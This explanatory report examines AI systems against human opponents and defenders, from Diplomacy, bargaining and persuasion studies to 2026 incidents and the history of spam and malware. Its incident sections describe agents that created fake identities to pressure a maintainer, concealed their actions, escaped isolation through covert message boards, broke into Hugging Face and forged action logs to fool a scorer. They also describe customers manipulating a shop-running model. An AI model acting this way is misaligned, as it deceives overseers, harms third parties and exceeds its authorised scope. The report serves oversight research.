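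In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and models negotiate without having them play each other. They used a language model to label eight tactics, such as building rapport and discussing moves, in records of human games. Players who used any of the tactics tended to gain more territory. Language models given the same situations used a different mix of tactics, though further training on human games brought them closer to the human mix. Talking more like successful players won't necessarily make a model more successful, because players in strong positions may simply have more to talk about.

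### Deceiving and detecting

In hidden-role games, a few players secretly work against the rest. In the video game Among Us, impostors try to eliminate the crew, who complete tasks and hold short meetings to vote out suspects. Werewolf and Avalon work similarly. These games can measure deception and the detection of it separately, because each is the job of a different role.

According to *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), earlier studies found that reasoning models are often better at deceiving than at detecting deception, with similar gaps in Avalon, Werewolf and other games. The gap is hard to interpret because the models were playing each other. A deceiver's score depends on how easily the other players are fooled, so models will look good at lying if they are all bad at detecting lies. The results don't show how a model would do against experienced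 human players.

People aren't necessarily good at spotting lies either. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, players marked which of their own messages were lies and which messages from others they suspected were lies. They told each other 45 lies and suspected 162 messages, but only five of those were actually lies. Marking 162 messages at random would have caught about three.

Those games also give some evidence of how people treat a player they suspect is a machine. People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, about twice the rate for messages from other people. Yet an automated check found that Cicero broke its commitments to people less often than they broke theirs to each other, although about half of the check's detections were false. People also lied to Cicero more than to each other. The published rates are 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to people, but both are shares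 of all human messages. As shares of the messages each group received, the rates are about 5% and 2%, a smaller relative difference but still a large one.

It is less clear how well players could tell which opponents were Cicero. Their average score for identifying it, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, and returning players did better than new ones. But Cicero held about four of the other six seats in a typical game, so if the score measured success at finding Cicero, a player who labelled every opponent a bot would also have scored about 0.81.

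### Bargaining with a known machine

If people know a negotiator is a machine, it may get worse terms before it has done anything. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played in groups of three, dividing 12 points with money at stake. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. The screen labelled some players as AI, but every player was human, so differences in skill between people and AI couldn't explain the result.

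In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering about 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. Other players also left AI-labelled players out of deals slightly more often, but most of the loss came from worse terms in the deals that included them. The gap didn't clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners. Cicero played anonymously, so its results may overstate how well it would have done if everyone had known it was an AI.

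The effect depends on the setting and the description. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) studied an auction in which two bidders compete for 100 points and both pay their final bids. A bidder who has offered 95 against a rival's 100 loses 95 points by stopping but only 5 by winning at 105, so both sides have a reason to keep raising. Almost 1,400 people each played 30 rounds against either another person or one of two trained programs that weren't language models.

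Ferraz and Houf told the participants nothing false. People who read that they were, or might be, facing a human pushed the median price up by 6.7 points, while those who read that they might be facing a machine trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8. The plain label "an AI" had no detectable effect. Whatever participants had read, both players finished in profit in 14.9% of human pairs, compared with 5.1% of pairs that included a program. Some human pairs had settled into taking turns winning at low prices. The programs had learned from 206 human pairs, and both players had finished in profit in only 28 of them, so the training data contained few examples of such turn-taking.

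Neither experiment had a language model negotiate with people. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a large competition, also between AI agents, in which entrants wrote the agents' instructions. Warmth was crucial to success, and dominant agents secured more for themselves in the deals they reached. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether such findings carry over to people.

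Anthropic's Project Vend comes closer to everyday bargaining with people. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The customers, nearly all of them staff, talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods through the office chat system. When one customer questioned the point of a staff discount when nearly every customer was staff, the model agreed and announced an end to the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

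In a second phase, newer models, better tools and another agent acting as manager improved the shop's finances, but customers still talked it into bad decisions. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tried the system in their newsroom late in 2025, persuaded it to cut its prices to zero and give away a games console. They also used forged documents to override the agent meant to supervise it. The shop lost more than $1,000.

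The journalists were trying to break the system and had little to lose, so the losses were larger than ordinary customers would cause. Still, the model faced people who knew what they were dealing with, could try again the next day and could tell each other what worked. The discount codes also show that persistence is different from skill against people. The model kept the shop running through repeated setbacks, but it couldn't hold its position on discounts when a customer asked again.

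### Persuasion against experts

Models do much better when their job is to persuade someone who is willing to listen. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched people with a human or AI persuader for a text conversation, usually about a British policy question. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The listeners didn't know whether their persuader was a person or an AI, and nothing depended on their answers.

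The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale of agreement, they moved listeners 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, while AI moved listeners by about 14 points.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the system that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their effect on listeners rose by about one point, which could be due to chance, and AI remained 4.1 points ahead.

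The AI normally wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from volume, with no sign that it needed a better model of the listener. Similarly, in the earlier persuasion experiment, o3 won people over without having worked out what they knew.

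In another study, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, however, the AI's effect among people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

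Many listeners began by disagreeing, and the AI persuaded 48% of them. But like the people in the o3 experiment, they weren't trying to stop it. The debaters were real rivals who studied the AI, but they never had to argue against it in the same conversation. An experiment in which a debater could warn the listener about the AI's methods would be closer to a contest with a defender.

### A shooting game against human teams

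*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a game where two teams of two fight to hold a zone for eight seconds. About twice a second, a language model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, chose whether each agent would head for the zone, fight, defend or retreat. Separately trained programs did the moving and shooting. The researchers compared this system with hand-written rules and with a program that had learned the whole game at once.

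| Agent | Won against the language-model system | Won against human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing skills | – | 25.6% of 90 games |
| Hand-written rules | 51.5% of 1,000 games | 13.3% of 90 |
| One program trained on everything | 19.2% of 1,000 games | 1.1% of 90 |

Results between machines did not predict results against people well. The hand-written rules did about as well as the language-model system when the two played each other, but won only half as often against human teams. The program trained on everything killed about two opponents for each death in games between machines and won almost a fifth of its games against the language-model system, but it won only one of 90 games against people.

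Only 15 people took part, apparently knowing that they faced AI, and each seems to have played about six one-minute games against each kind of agent. Differences between the 15 may explain some of the gap between 25.6% and 13.3%. Despite playing so little, they soon noticed habits in the agents. Several said that the rule-based agents always left to find a health pack at about the same level of damage. A player who knows this can wait beside the pack. One person said that the language-model team kept splitting up in the same way, with one agent taking the zone and the other shooting from a distance.

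### What a first win leaves out

The table compares how much the people in these contests knew and what they could gain or lose.

| Contest | Did people know? | Time to learn its habits | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, 2022 | Not told during games | About three games, without usernames | League ranking |
| Cicero, 2024 | Told that a machine was playing | One or more games of about three hours | Fee of at least $70 a game |
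| Auction programs | Depended on the condition | 30 rounds | Cash bonus |
| Project Vend | Yes | Weeks | Free or cheap goods |
| Persuasion | No | A median of 10 to 14 minutes | None, or up to £1 |
| Shooting game | Apparently | About six short games | None reported |

Time matters because people can pool what they learn. Suppose a system has a weakness, and each game gives an opponent a 1% chance of discovering it. Someone who plays three games has about a 3% chance. Cicero's opponents filled 240 seats in 2022. If they had all known what they were playing and compared notes, there would have been a 91% chance that at least one of them found such a weakness, and everyone could then have used it in every later game. But Cicero played anonymously, so its opponents didn't know they were facing the same program and had no reason to compare notes.

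The 1% figure is invented, but KataGo's blind spot shows that a strong program can have this kind of weakness. Cicero, the auction programs and the AI persuaders didn't learn from their interactions with people, so a trick that worked once would probably have kept working until a developer changed the program.

More time doesn't always help people, however. The debaters had the AI's instructions and its suggested replies but still couldn't match it, because people can't learn to type 300 words in a second. Studying a system helps when it has a pattern people can exploit, such as giving in to a customer who asks twice. When the AI's advantage is speed, people do better to change the conditions, as the researchers did when they slowed the AI down.

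## What do AI agents do after people catch them?

Two incidents in July 2026 left detailed records of AI agents dealing with people who could refuse their code, revoke their passwords and switch them off. One took place during a test at AISI. In the other, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

An agent that is caught can respond in four ways. Suppose the administrator has just withdrawn its access to the customer records. The agent can stop looking. It can repeat itself, by retrying or moving on to the next folder as it would after any other error. It can conceal what it did, for example by deleting its search history. Or it can replan around her, choosing its next move based on what she now knows and will probably do. Only replanning requires the agent to predict how she will react.

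### A maintainer says no

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine exercise in which seven models with open internet access made 122 attempts at a security challenge. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer has to approve it. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer saw that the code was malicious and refused.

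When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent concealed the nature of its earlier activity by editing it to look harmless. It also considered continuing under a new identity. That was at least the beginning of replanning around a person, because a new name helps only if people have stopped trusting the old ones. But AISI says only that the agent considered this, and the agent had already been inventing identities before anyone objected.

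AISI's staff discovered the activity separately on the morning of 28 July, three days after it began, when their monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using that network to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert, so the agent had no chance to respond to this second discovery.

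AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and nobody had told the agents not to contact people. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. This doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

AISI also can't say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. If it thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, its lies are weaker evidence of its willingness to deceive real people. They are still about as useful for judging its skill at deception, since a real person read them and wasn't fooled.

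The incident doesn't show how common this response is. If we treat it as one challenge followed by one concealment, the usual 95% confidence interval for how often such an agent would conceal its actions when challenged runs from 2.5% to 100%.

In February 2026, another agent had already published an attack on the maintainer who had rejected its code. This went beyond resubmitting the code, because it targeted a person. The agent may have been trying to change the maintainer's mind through public pressure, or it may have been imitating how people quarrel online, much as Cicero's excuse about a girlfriend probably imitated human players.

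### When did Hugging Face notice?

The Hugging Face intrusion grew out of a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

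Published accounts differ on how long the attack lasted. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's summary, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions from the early morning of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, almost four and a half days. According to an excerpt from the same company report in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

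Both figures can be right, because the longer period includes two days in which the agents looked for a way in from a hijacked computer elsewhere. According to the reconstruction by Wijk and colleagues, the agents first extracted files from a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, 57 and a half hours before the last recorded action.

Hugging Face most likely discovered the intrusion on Monday 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the agents' last action to that Monday, after the security team had cut network access. If that date is right, the agents had the whole weekend before anyone stopped them.

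OpenAI learned of its part a week later. On 19 July it received an alert about its own systems, and the next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When it contacted Hugging Face, it learned that the company had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, based on a conference talk. In its later technical report, OpenAI gives 17 July and says it was asking only whether the attack had affected its own data at that point.

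### After the lockout

Some agents were still running when Hugging Face locked them out, and Wijk and colleagues report the reasoning of three of them. One noted that a password-like token had expired and decided to wait. Another attributed an error message to maintenance or heavy traffic and also decided to wait. The third recognised that its credential was no longer valid and told the other agents that this route had stopped working.

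In the reported passages, none of the three agents considered that a person might have shut them out. Two treated the loss of access like a server crash, for which waiting would have been sensible. The third gave up one route, but we don't know whether it would have accepted losing the others. Three passages can't represent every agent that lost access, but none of these shows an agent replanning around the defenders.

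By noze's figures, the agents took 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th, a drop from about 320 an hour to 80. Most of this drop had nothing to do with the defenders, so it is not good evidence that the agents had grown cautious. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them unexpectedly.

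So when Hugging Face's team cut access a day and a half later, it was dealing with the remains of the attack. We don't know how the coordinators would have responded. They had organised hundreds of agents into teams, and they might have worked out that someone was evicting them.

The agents had made some preparations for losing access. According to noze, they had set up programs on eleven machines that restarted if something stopped them. This would help against a defender, but it would help equally against crashes, which had been a frequent problem for these agents, so they may not have had a defender in mind.

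### Catching agents without stopping them

Staff at OpenAI had noticed related behaviour several times before the attack. In May, agents stuck on unsolvable tasks began leaving notes for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages. Around the end of the month, a team saw one of these agents using this message board and reaching the internet without permission. The table is based on OpenAI's account of what followed.

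| Date | What staff found | What they did | What agents did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network and passing messages | Let the test continue | Kept going, and overloaded the package service on 4 July |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of the service | Took it offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known routes | New runs set up another message board on 8 July |
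| 19–20 July | Agents had gained control of a wider group of computers | Stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts and later shut down the main model | Had no opportunity to respond |

The second row is weaker evidence of agents adapting to a defender than it first appears. OpenAI closed the agents' channel, and within about a day of restarting its tests, agents were communicating through a different part of the same service. But the July agents were new runs, and OpenAI had wiped the old messages. The agent that started the main message board on 8 July was looking for a way to cheat on its own task. It discovered that it could create folders in the shared service, and about seven hours later it realised that other agents could read the folder names. Its reported reasoning doesn't mention that OpenAI had closed an earlier channel.

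There may still be a connection through training. OpenAI says these agents' model had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. Training could have rewarded looking for such channels, and the habit would have remained after OpenAI deleted the messages. An opponent can learn across attempts in this way even if no individual agent remembers the previous attempt or knows that anyone is trying to stop it.

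What agents leave behind can have a similar effect. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a stored key and some code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. In AISI's test, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Catching an agent is therefore not enough if its tools and accounts remain available, because later agents can use them without understanding the defender.

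### Whom were the agents hiding from?

Hugging Face's investigators inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most were more interested in how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to calculate the secret codes that would prove they had broken into their targets. They didn't submit these codes, because they believed the scorer would read a record of their actions and reject any code they hadn't obtained through the specified flaw.

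Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when recruitment peaked. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The researchers had no time to check these labels in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

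The agents could have passed by submitting the codes, but they spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI had never set up. Some developed ways to make the record show one command while they ran another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain such forgeries, though all those the investigators found were small tests.

This is more sophisticated than getting past a locked folder, because the agents were reasoning about what an examiner would conclude from their records. They warned newcomers not to look at the codes too early, in case the record gave them away. They expected the examiner to be careful but to apply the same rule every time, and didn't have to consider how the examiner might change the exam after noticing the forgeries.

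The agents also often responded to automated security checks. For example, when a scanner rejected a file because it contained a stolen password, one agent planned to disguise the password. In these cases, the agents were responding to detection by static restrictions, not by people.

Attempts to evade people were much rarer. Agents wrote bland descriptions of their malicious changes to Hugging Face's code, which might have reassured anyone who glanced at them. One agent considered keeping a method secret from the other agents so that their use of it wouldn't prompt Hugging Face to fix the flaw it relied on. This is the clearest reported example from the incident of an agent anticipating how defenders would respond. But the agent was thinking about a discovery that hadn't happened yet, so we don't know what it would have done after one.

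Hugging Face's first statement also mentioned "decoy activity", which would suggest more deliberate deception of its staff. The company gave no details, and it wrote the statement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Wijk and colleagues could have missed serious cases because they had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably.

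### Did anything make them stop?

The agents' reasoning contradicts the suggestion in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) that the AI didn't know it was hacking. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and another argued for continuing because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, while another avoided changing or deleting Hugging Face's machines but carried on with the attack. These agents were responding to their own doubts, since nobody had caught them yet.

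In the best example of an agent stopping after an objection, the objection came from another agent, not a person. The first agent had gained access to an email account and wanted to use it to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked for consent on the message board. A second agent replied that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, and vetoed the plan. The first agent accepted the veto and didn't send the email.

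That restraint contrasts with the fake identities in AISI's test, although both agents were carrying out unauthorised attacks. It also shows that an agent willing to override a company's security may still obey an objection from a source it accepts. The agents treated the message board as an authority. When they came across exposed secrets, some reported them to the board, but in the roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a person, and none of those agents did.

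Neither incident shows how the agents would have responded to an order to stop from the people running the test. OpenAI took away the agents' access and then shut them down, while AISI ended the runs. The maintainer who refused the malicious code was a stranger with no authority over the agent. As Christiano pointed out about prompts, an agent may keep going when other people resist and still obey whoever sets its task.

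### How much depended on slow defenders?

There is much stronger evidence that agents repeat their attempts than that they replan. Agents carried on through errors, blocks and revoked passwords, and they succeeded at Hugging Face largely because nobody responded for most of the attack. Forlini reports that, according to Hugging Face, most of the 17,600 actions failed. Under the retry model, it is unusual to get away with so many failures.

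About 12,700 of the actions took place from 11 July onwards. If half of them failed, and each failure had a one in 1,000 chance of prompting a response, the agents would have had only about a 0.2% chance of finishing without prompting any response. This estimate is rough, because real failures come in bursts and some happened on computers that Hugging Face couldn't see. It still suggests that the chance of a response to any one failure that weekend was well below one in 1,000.

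Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced warning signs, according to noze, but the alerts had too low a priority and nobody put them together in time. Until somebody responded, the agents faced something close to a passive obstacle. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI says the agents went from running their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A responder who cut off the first server that afternoon would have interrupted the attack before most of the damage, though the agents could have tried to get back in. We can't tell from this incident how well they would have done against someone who was watching.

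OpenAI took longer to act. Its staff first linked an alert to the ExploitGym agents on 27 June but didn't stop the test for good until 20 July, 23 days later. OpenAI concedes that some of the first signals could have triggered an earlier response. The people who responded quickly did much better. The maintainer refused the code when it arrived, and a member of the public who suspected another of the agent's files opened it only in a secure environment built for malicious software. AISI still warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

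Developers could find out more by recreating the moment of discovery in a closed test. They could pause an agent just after it has broken a rule, copy the run several times, and give each copy a different reply to its next request. One would get a technical error, another a refusal from a stranger who had noticed what it was doing, and a third an order to stop from its operator. If the agent responded to the error and the refusal in the same way, it would be treating the person as an obstacle. If it changed its approach only after the refusal, the developers could see whether it was apologising, covering its tracks or looking for a way around the person who had caught it, and then let that person respond again.

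## What do spam, malware and fraud show about persistence against defenders?

Defenders have been catching spammers, malware authors and card fraudsters for decades, and many of those caught have come back. These contests last months or years, so unlike most tests of AI agents, they show what happens long after an attacker is first caught.

### Filters that expect a disguise

A simple spam filter learns from mail that people have sorted. It scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in ordinary mail, and blocks messages whose total score is too high. Early filters of this kind worked well until spammers began adding low-scoring words and breaking up high-scoring ones with punctuation. Engineers changed the filters to catch these tricks, and spammers found new ones.

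*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this cycle as a game in which each side has costs and payoffs. Earlier methods for learning from data that change over time relied on the assumption that the changes didn't depend on the filter, which meant treating spam as a passive obstacle.

Suppose the filter blocks any message that scores above zero, and a spammer's message scores 7. Each innocent word the spammer adds lowers the score by 2 and costs one unit, and getting the message through is worth 20 units. Adding four words lowers the score to −1 and leaves a profit of 16 units. A message that scored 50 would need 25 words, which would cost more than the 20 units the message is worth, so the spammer wouldn't disguise it.

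A filter designed to account for this can predict what disguised messages will look like. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 ordinary messages contain a certain combination of words, but only 1 in 10,000 spam messages does. A filter that doesn't account for disguises lets that combination through. If spammers would find it worthwhile to disguise another 200 of every 10,000 spam messages with this combination, a mailbox with equal amounts of spam and ordinary mail would have 201 spam messages containing it for every 10 ordinary ones. The filter should then block the combination, unless losing an ordinary message is more than about 20 times as bad as letting in a spam message.

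Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 ordinary messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The table shows how many spam messages got through when the penalty for blocking ordinary mail was lowest.

| Filter | No disguise | Innocent words added | Words replaced by synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuspecting | 94 | 481 | 408 |
| Expects a disguise | – | 93 | 164 |

The spammer in this test was an algorithm with exact information about how the filter that didn't account for disguises worked, and the better filter had exact information about the spammer's costs. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the first assumption unrealistic and study how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to evade it. The spammer's algorithm also didn't account for a filter designed to anticipate disguises. This put the better filter one step ahead of its opponent, which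 is also the best position in the two-thirds guessing game.

When Dalvi and colleagues let spammers and the filter keep adapting to each other, the two sides never reached a stable outcome. Spammers added the most innocent words, which made those words look suspicious, so spammers dropped them. The words then began to look innocent again, and spammers went back to them. Both sides adapted in every round but kept returning to earlier strategies. The filter designed to account for disguised spam still did better throughout than one that wasn't.

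This simulated spammer could only choose words from a list, but a real one can try something that isn't on any list. Dalvi and colleagues therefore expected filters to always need regular help from people. Card fraud has a similar cycle. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with nearly the same title, gives the example of fraudsters who learn that very large transactions attract attention and switch to smaller ones.

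### Conficker and its author

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix four weeks earlier, but many people hadn't installed it. Within months the worm had infected millions of computers. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 of the defenders to describe the contest that followed.

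Each infected computer generated a daily list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them to receive instructions. The worm's author or authors needed to register only one of these addresses, but defenders had to block all of them.

Researchers soon worked out how the worm generated its lists, and some began registering the listed addresses. The worm soon had two versions with separate lists. CircleID's *The story of Conficker and industry response* (2009) estimates that registering 500 addresses a day at commercial prices would have cost thousands of dollars daily. A security company had recently tried the same defence against Srizbi, a network of infected computers that sent spam, but ran out of money after about two weeks.

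This time, the organisations that run the address system helped the defenders. ICANN, the system's coordinating body, agreed to waive its fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. When Microsoft and its partners announced their working group on 12 February 2009, they had already registered every address the worm would use for the next ten days.

Four days later, researchers found a version of Conficker that could receive updates without contacting any of these addresses. Another version followed within weeks. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and other domains. Infected computers could also pass updates directly to one another. The defenders had less than three weeks to get more than 100 countries to cooperate.

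The larger number of addresses made it much more likely that defenders would miss one. If they had a one in 10,000 chance of missing any given address, they would miss at least one of 250 on about 2.5% of days, but at least one of 50,000 on 99% of days. Each mistake would matter less, though, because an infected computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses. If each computer chose its addresses at random, about 1% of them would try a given missed address that day.

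By late March, the working group's mailing list had at least 300 members, and some of them worried that the author was on the list. The group split into smaller teams. Most members were volunteers with other jobs, but nearly all the national registries cooperated, and on 1 April the defenders blocked every address.

In March, however, the defenders had missed two or three addresses on the older lists, which let the author update nearly a million computers to the new version. The defenders had won the contest over addresses, but the author could now reach these computers without any, through direct connections between them. About a week after 1 April, the author used those connections to install a program that sent spam and another that sold fake anti-virus software.

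The author released no further versions. Nearly everyone interviewed considered the defenders' effort at least a qualified success, because nobody had used the infected computers for a major attack. But they were judging their own work, and the Rendon Group notes that the author didn't seem to have tried very hard. The publicity may have scared the author off, or a quick profit may have been enough. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that in 2011 police arrested several people connected with the fake anti-virus business, which had taken in $72 million.

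Asghari and colleagues studied the infected computers after the worm's author abandoned them. Nearly a million were still infected about six years after the worm appeared, and national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. In September 2014, these computers were still checking for instructions at addresses that the defenders had taken over.

Conficker kept attempting contact for more than five years, and it survived well on computers whose owners did nothing about it. But each copy could only repeat the contact methods its author had given it, so the program could not adapt to the defenders once the author stopped revising it.

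### Takedowns and returns

When defenders seize an operation's servers, the people behind it can often build new ones. The table shows how soon four operations returned.

| Operation | What it did | Disruption | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srizbi | Sent spam | Late 2008 | After about two weeks |
| Emotet | Installed other criminals' malware | January 2021 | November 2021 |
| LockBit | Extorted money by locking files | February 2024 | Within a week |
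| Lumma | Stole passwords | May 2025 | Within weeks |

How long each operation stayed away depended partly on what it had lost. Police used Emotet's own servers to remove the program from infected computers, so its operators had to build a new network almost from scratch. LockBit only needed a new website to announce its return. It had a harder time winning back the criminals who carried out its attacks for a share of the ransom, although it was still releasing new versions of its software in September 2025.

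These dates measure persistence better than success, because an operation can reappear without regaining its former size. The list also includes only operations that returned. Counting those that disappeared would make takedowns look more effective, but some of the people behind them may have carried on under other names.

Google (2015) describes the general pattern as an arms race in which criminals adapt, or find systems that are still vulnerable, and resume. It argues for attacking what the whole trade depends on, and says it raised the black-market price of fake Google accounts by 30–40%. At a higher price, criminals can afford fewer attempts, though they can still try again.

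### Going after the bank account

In the retry model, persistence became much less useful once an administrator could permanently close a route. Someone selling fake medicines through spam is better off than the agent in that model. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that a seller can replace a lost web address within minutes for a few dollars, but that replacing a bank that accepts card payments can take weeks.

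Sellers depend on such banks because nearly all their revenue comes from card payments, more than 95% in an earlier study of a large online pharmacy. Banks consider these sellers risky, so they commonly hold back 10% of the revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A seller accused of a crime may lose all the money held back. A business that takes $1 million a month, with 10% held back for six months, has about $600,000 at stake. If it makes a profit of $20 on each order, it can pay for a new web address with one order but needs 30,000 orders to recover $600,000.

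There were also few banks to choose from. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found that three banks handled payments for 95% of the goods advertised in the spam they studied. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing those banks would not necessarily end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

McCoy and colleagues tried to place 676 orders with 40 sales programmes over about two years, and 429 succeeded. Each successful order showed which bank had handled the payment. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints that brand owners made to the card networks about sellers' accounts.

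The sellers of counterfeit software suffered most. In November 2011, Microsoft began a campaign of complaints against their bank accounts. The sellers had relied on four banks, three of which soon disappeared from the researchers' records. Savage (2013), one of the researchers, collected the sellers' announcements. On 22 November, one seller said that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing its sales programme while it looked for another bank. Two months later, a leading advertiser wrote that the trade seemed to be coming to an end.

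Microsoft was only partly responsible for this. An unrelated banking crisis hit one of the three banks at about the same time. Some sellers had also learned to recognise test purchases, so they may have refused the researchers' later orders without having lost their banks.

Pharmacies did better than software sellers. Some closed, took fewer orders or turned to riskier payment methods, but others found new banks. In February 2011, several of the largest moved together from one bank in Azerbaijan to another, probably because they shared a payment company. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the defenders' more focused campaign against software sellers. Depending on a few banks was therefore a weakness only if defenders kept targeting them.

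The surviving sellers adapted in turn. A conference abstract from USENIX (2016), a computing association, describes "bullet-proof" card-processing services that had become essential to online shops selling counterfeits. Defenders still had to make a test purchase to learn which account a shop was using, so the two sides now competed over whether the shop could recognise the test.

In the payment campaign, sellers found banks hard to replace, so defenders didn't need to block every attempt to sell. Conficker's author, by contrast, could generate more addresses with almost no effort, so defenders had to coordinate more than 100 registries and make very few mistakes. They kept this up largely by relying on volunteers, many of whom described burnout.

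### Where was the adaptation?

In most of these contests, people who understood their opponents decided how to adapt, and their programs carried out those decisions. Conficker's author noticed that defenders were registering the addresses and wrote a program that no longer depended on them. The author also followed security research closely, and the second version used an encryption method that researchers had published only about two and a half months earlier. Sellers moved their accounts after banks dropped them, and LockBit's operators put up another website.

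This limits what we can infer about AI from the history. People who combine persistence with adaptation can hold out for years against organised defenders, but it doesn't follow that a program good at getting past errors will learn to adapt as well. Conficker didn't. But Conficker couldn't rewrite itself, whereas a language-model agent can write code and read a defender's announcement, so we can't infer what such an agent could do from the worm's limits.

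Many of the people who adapted also had advantages that an agent caught by an administrator would lack. Conficker's author stayed anonymous and could spend weeks on each new version without losing access to anything. Spammers can adapt as a group without anyone understanding the filter very well, because those whose messages get through stay in business and others copy them. An agent with one account and an attentive administrator can't rely on thousands of others to fail first.

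Speed could favour an AI attacker. After discovering the 50,000-address version, the working group had a little under three weeks to prepare for it. If a model could produce an equivalent revision within an hour of each countermeasure, a group that depended on emails to national registries would fall behind, even if the model was no cleverer than Conficker's author.

### Malware that consults a model

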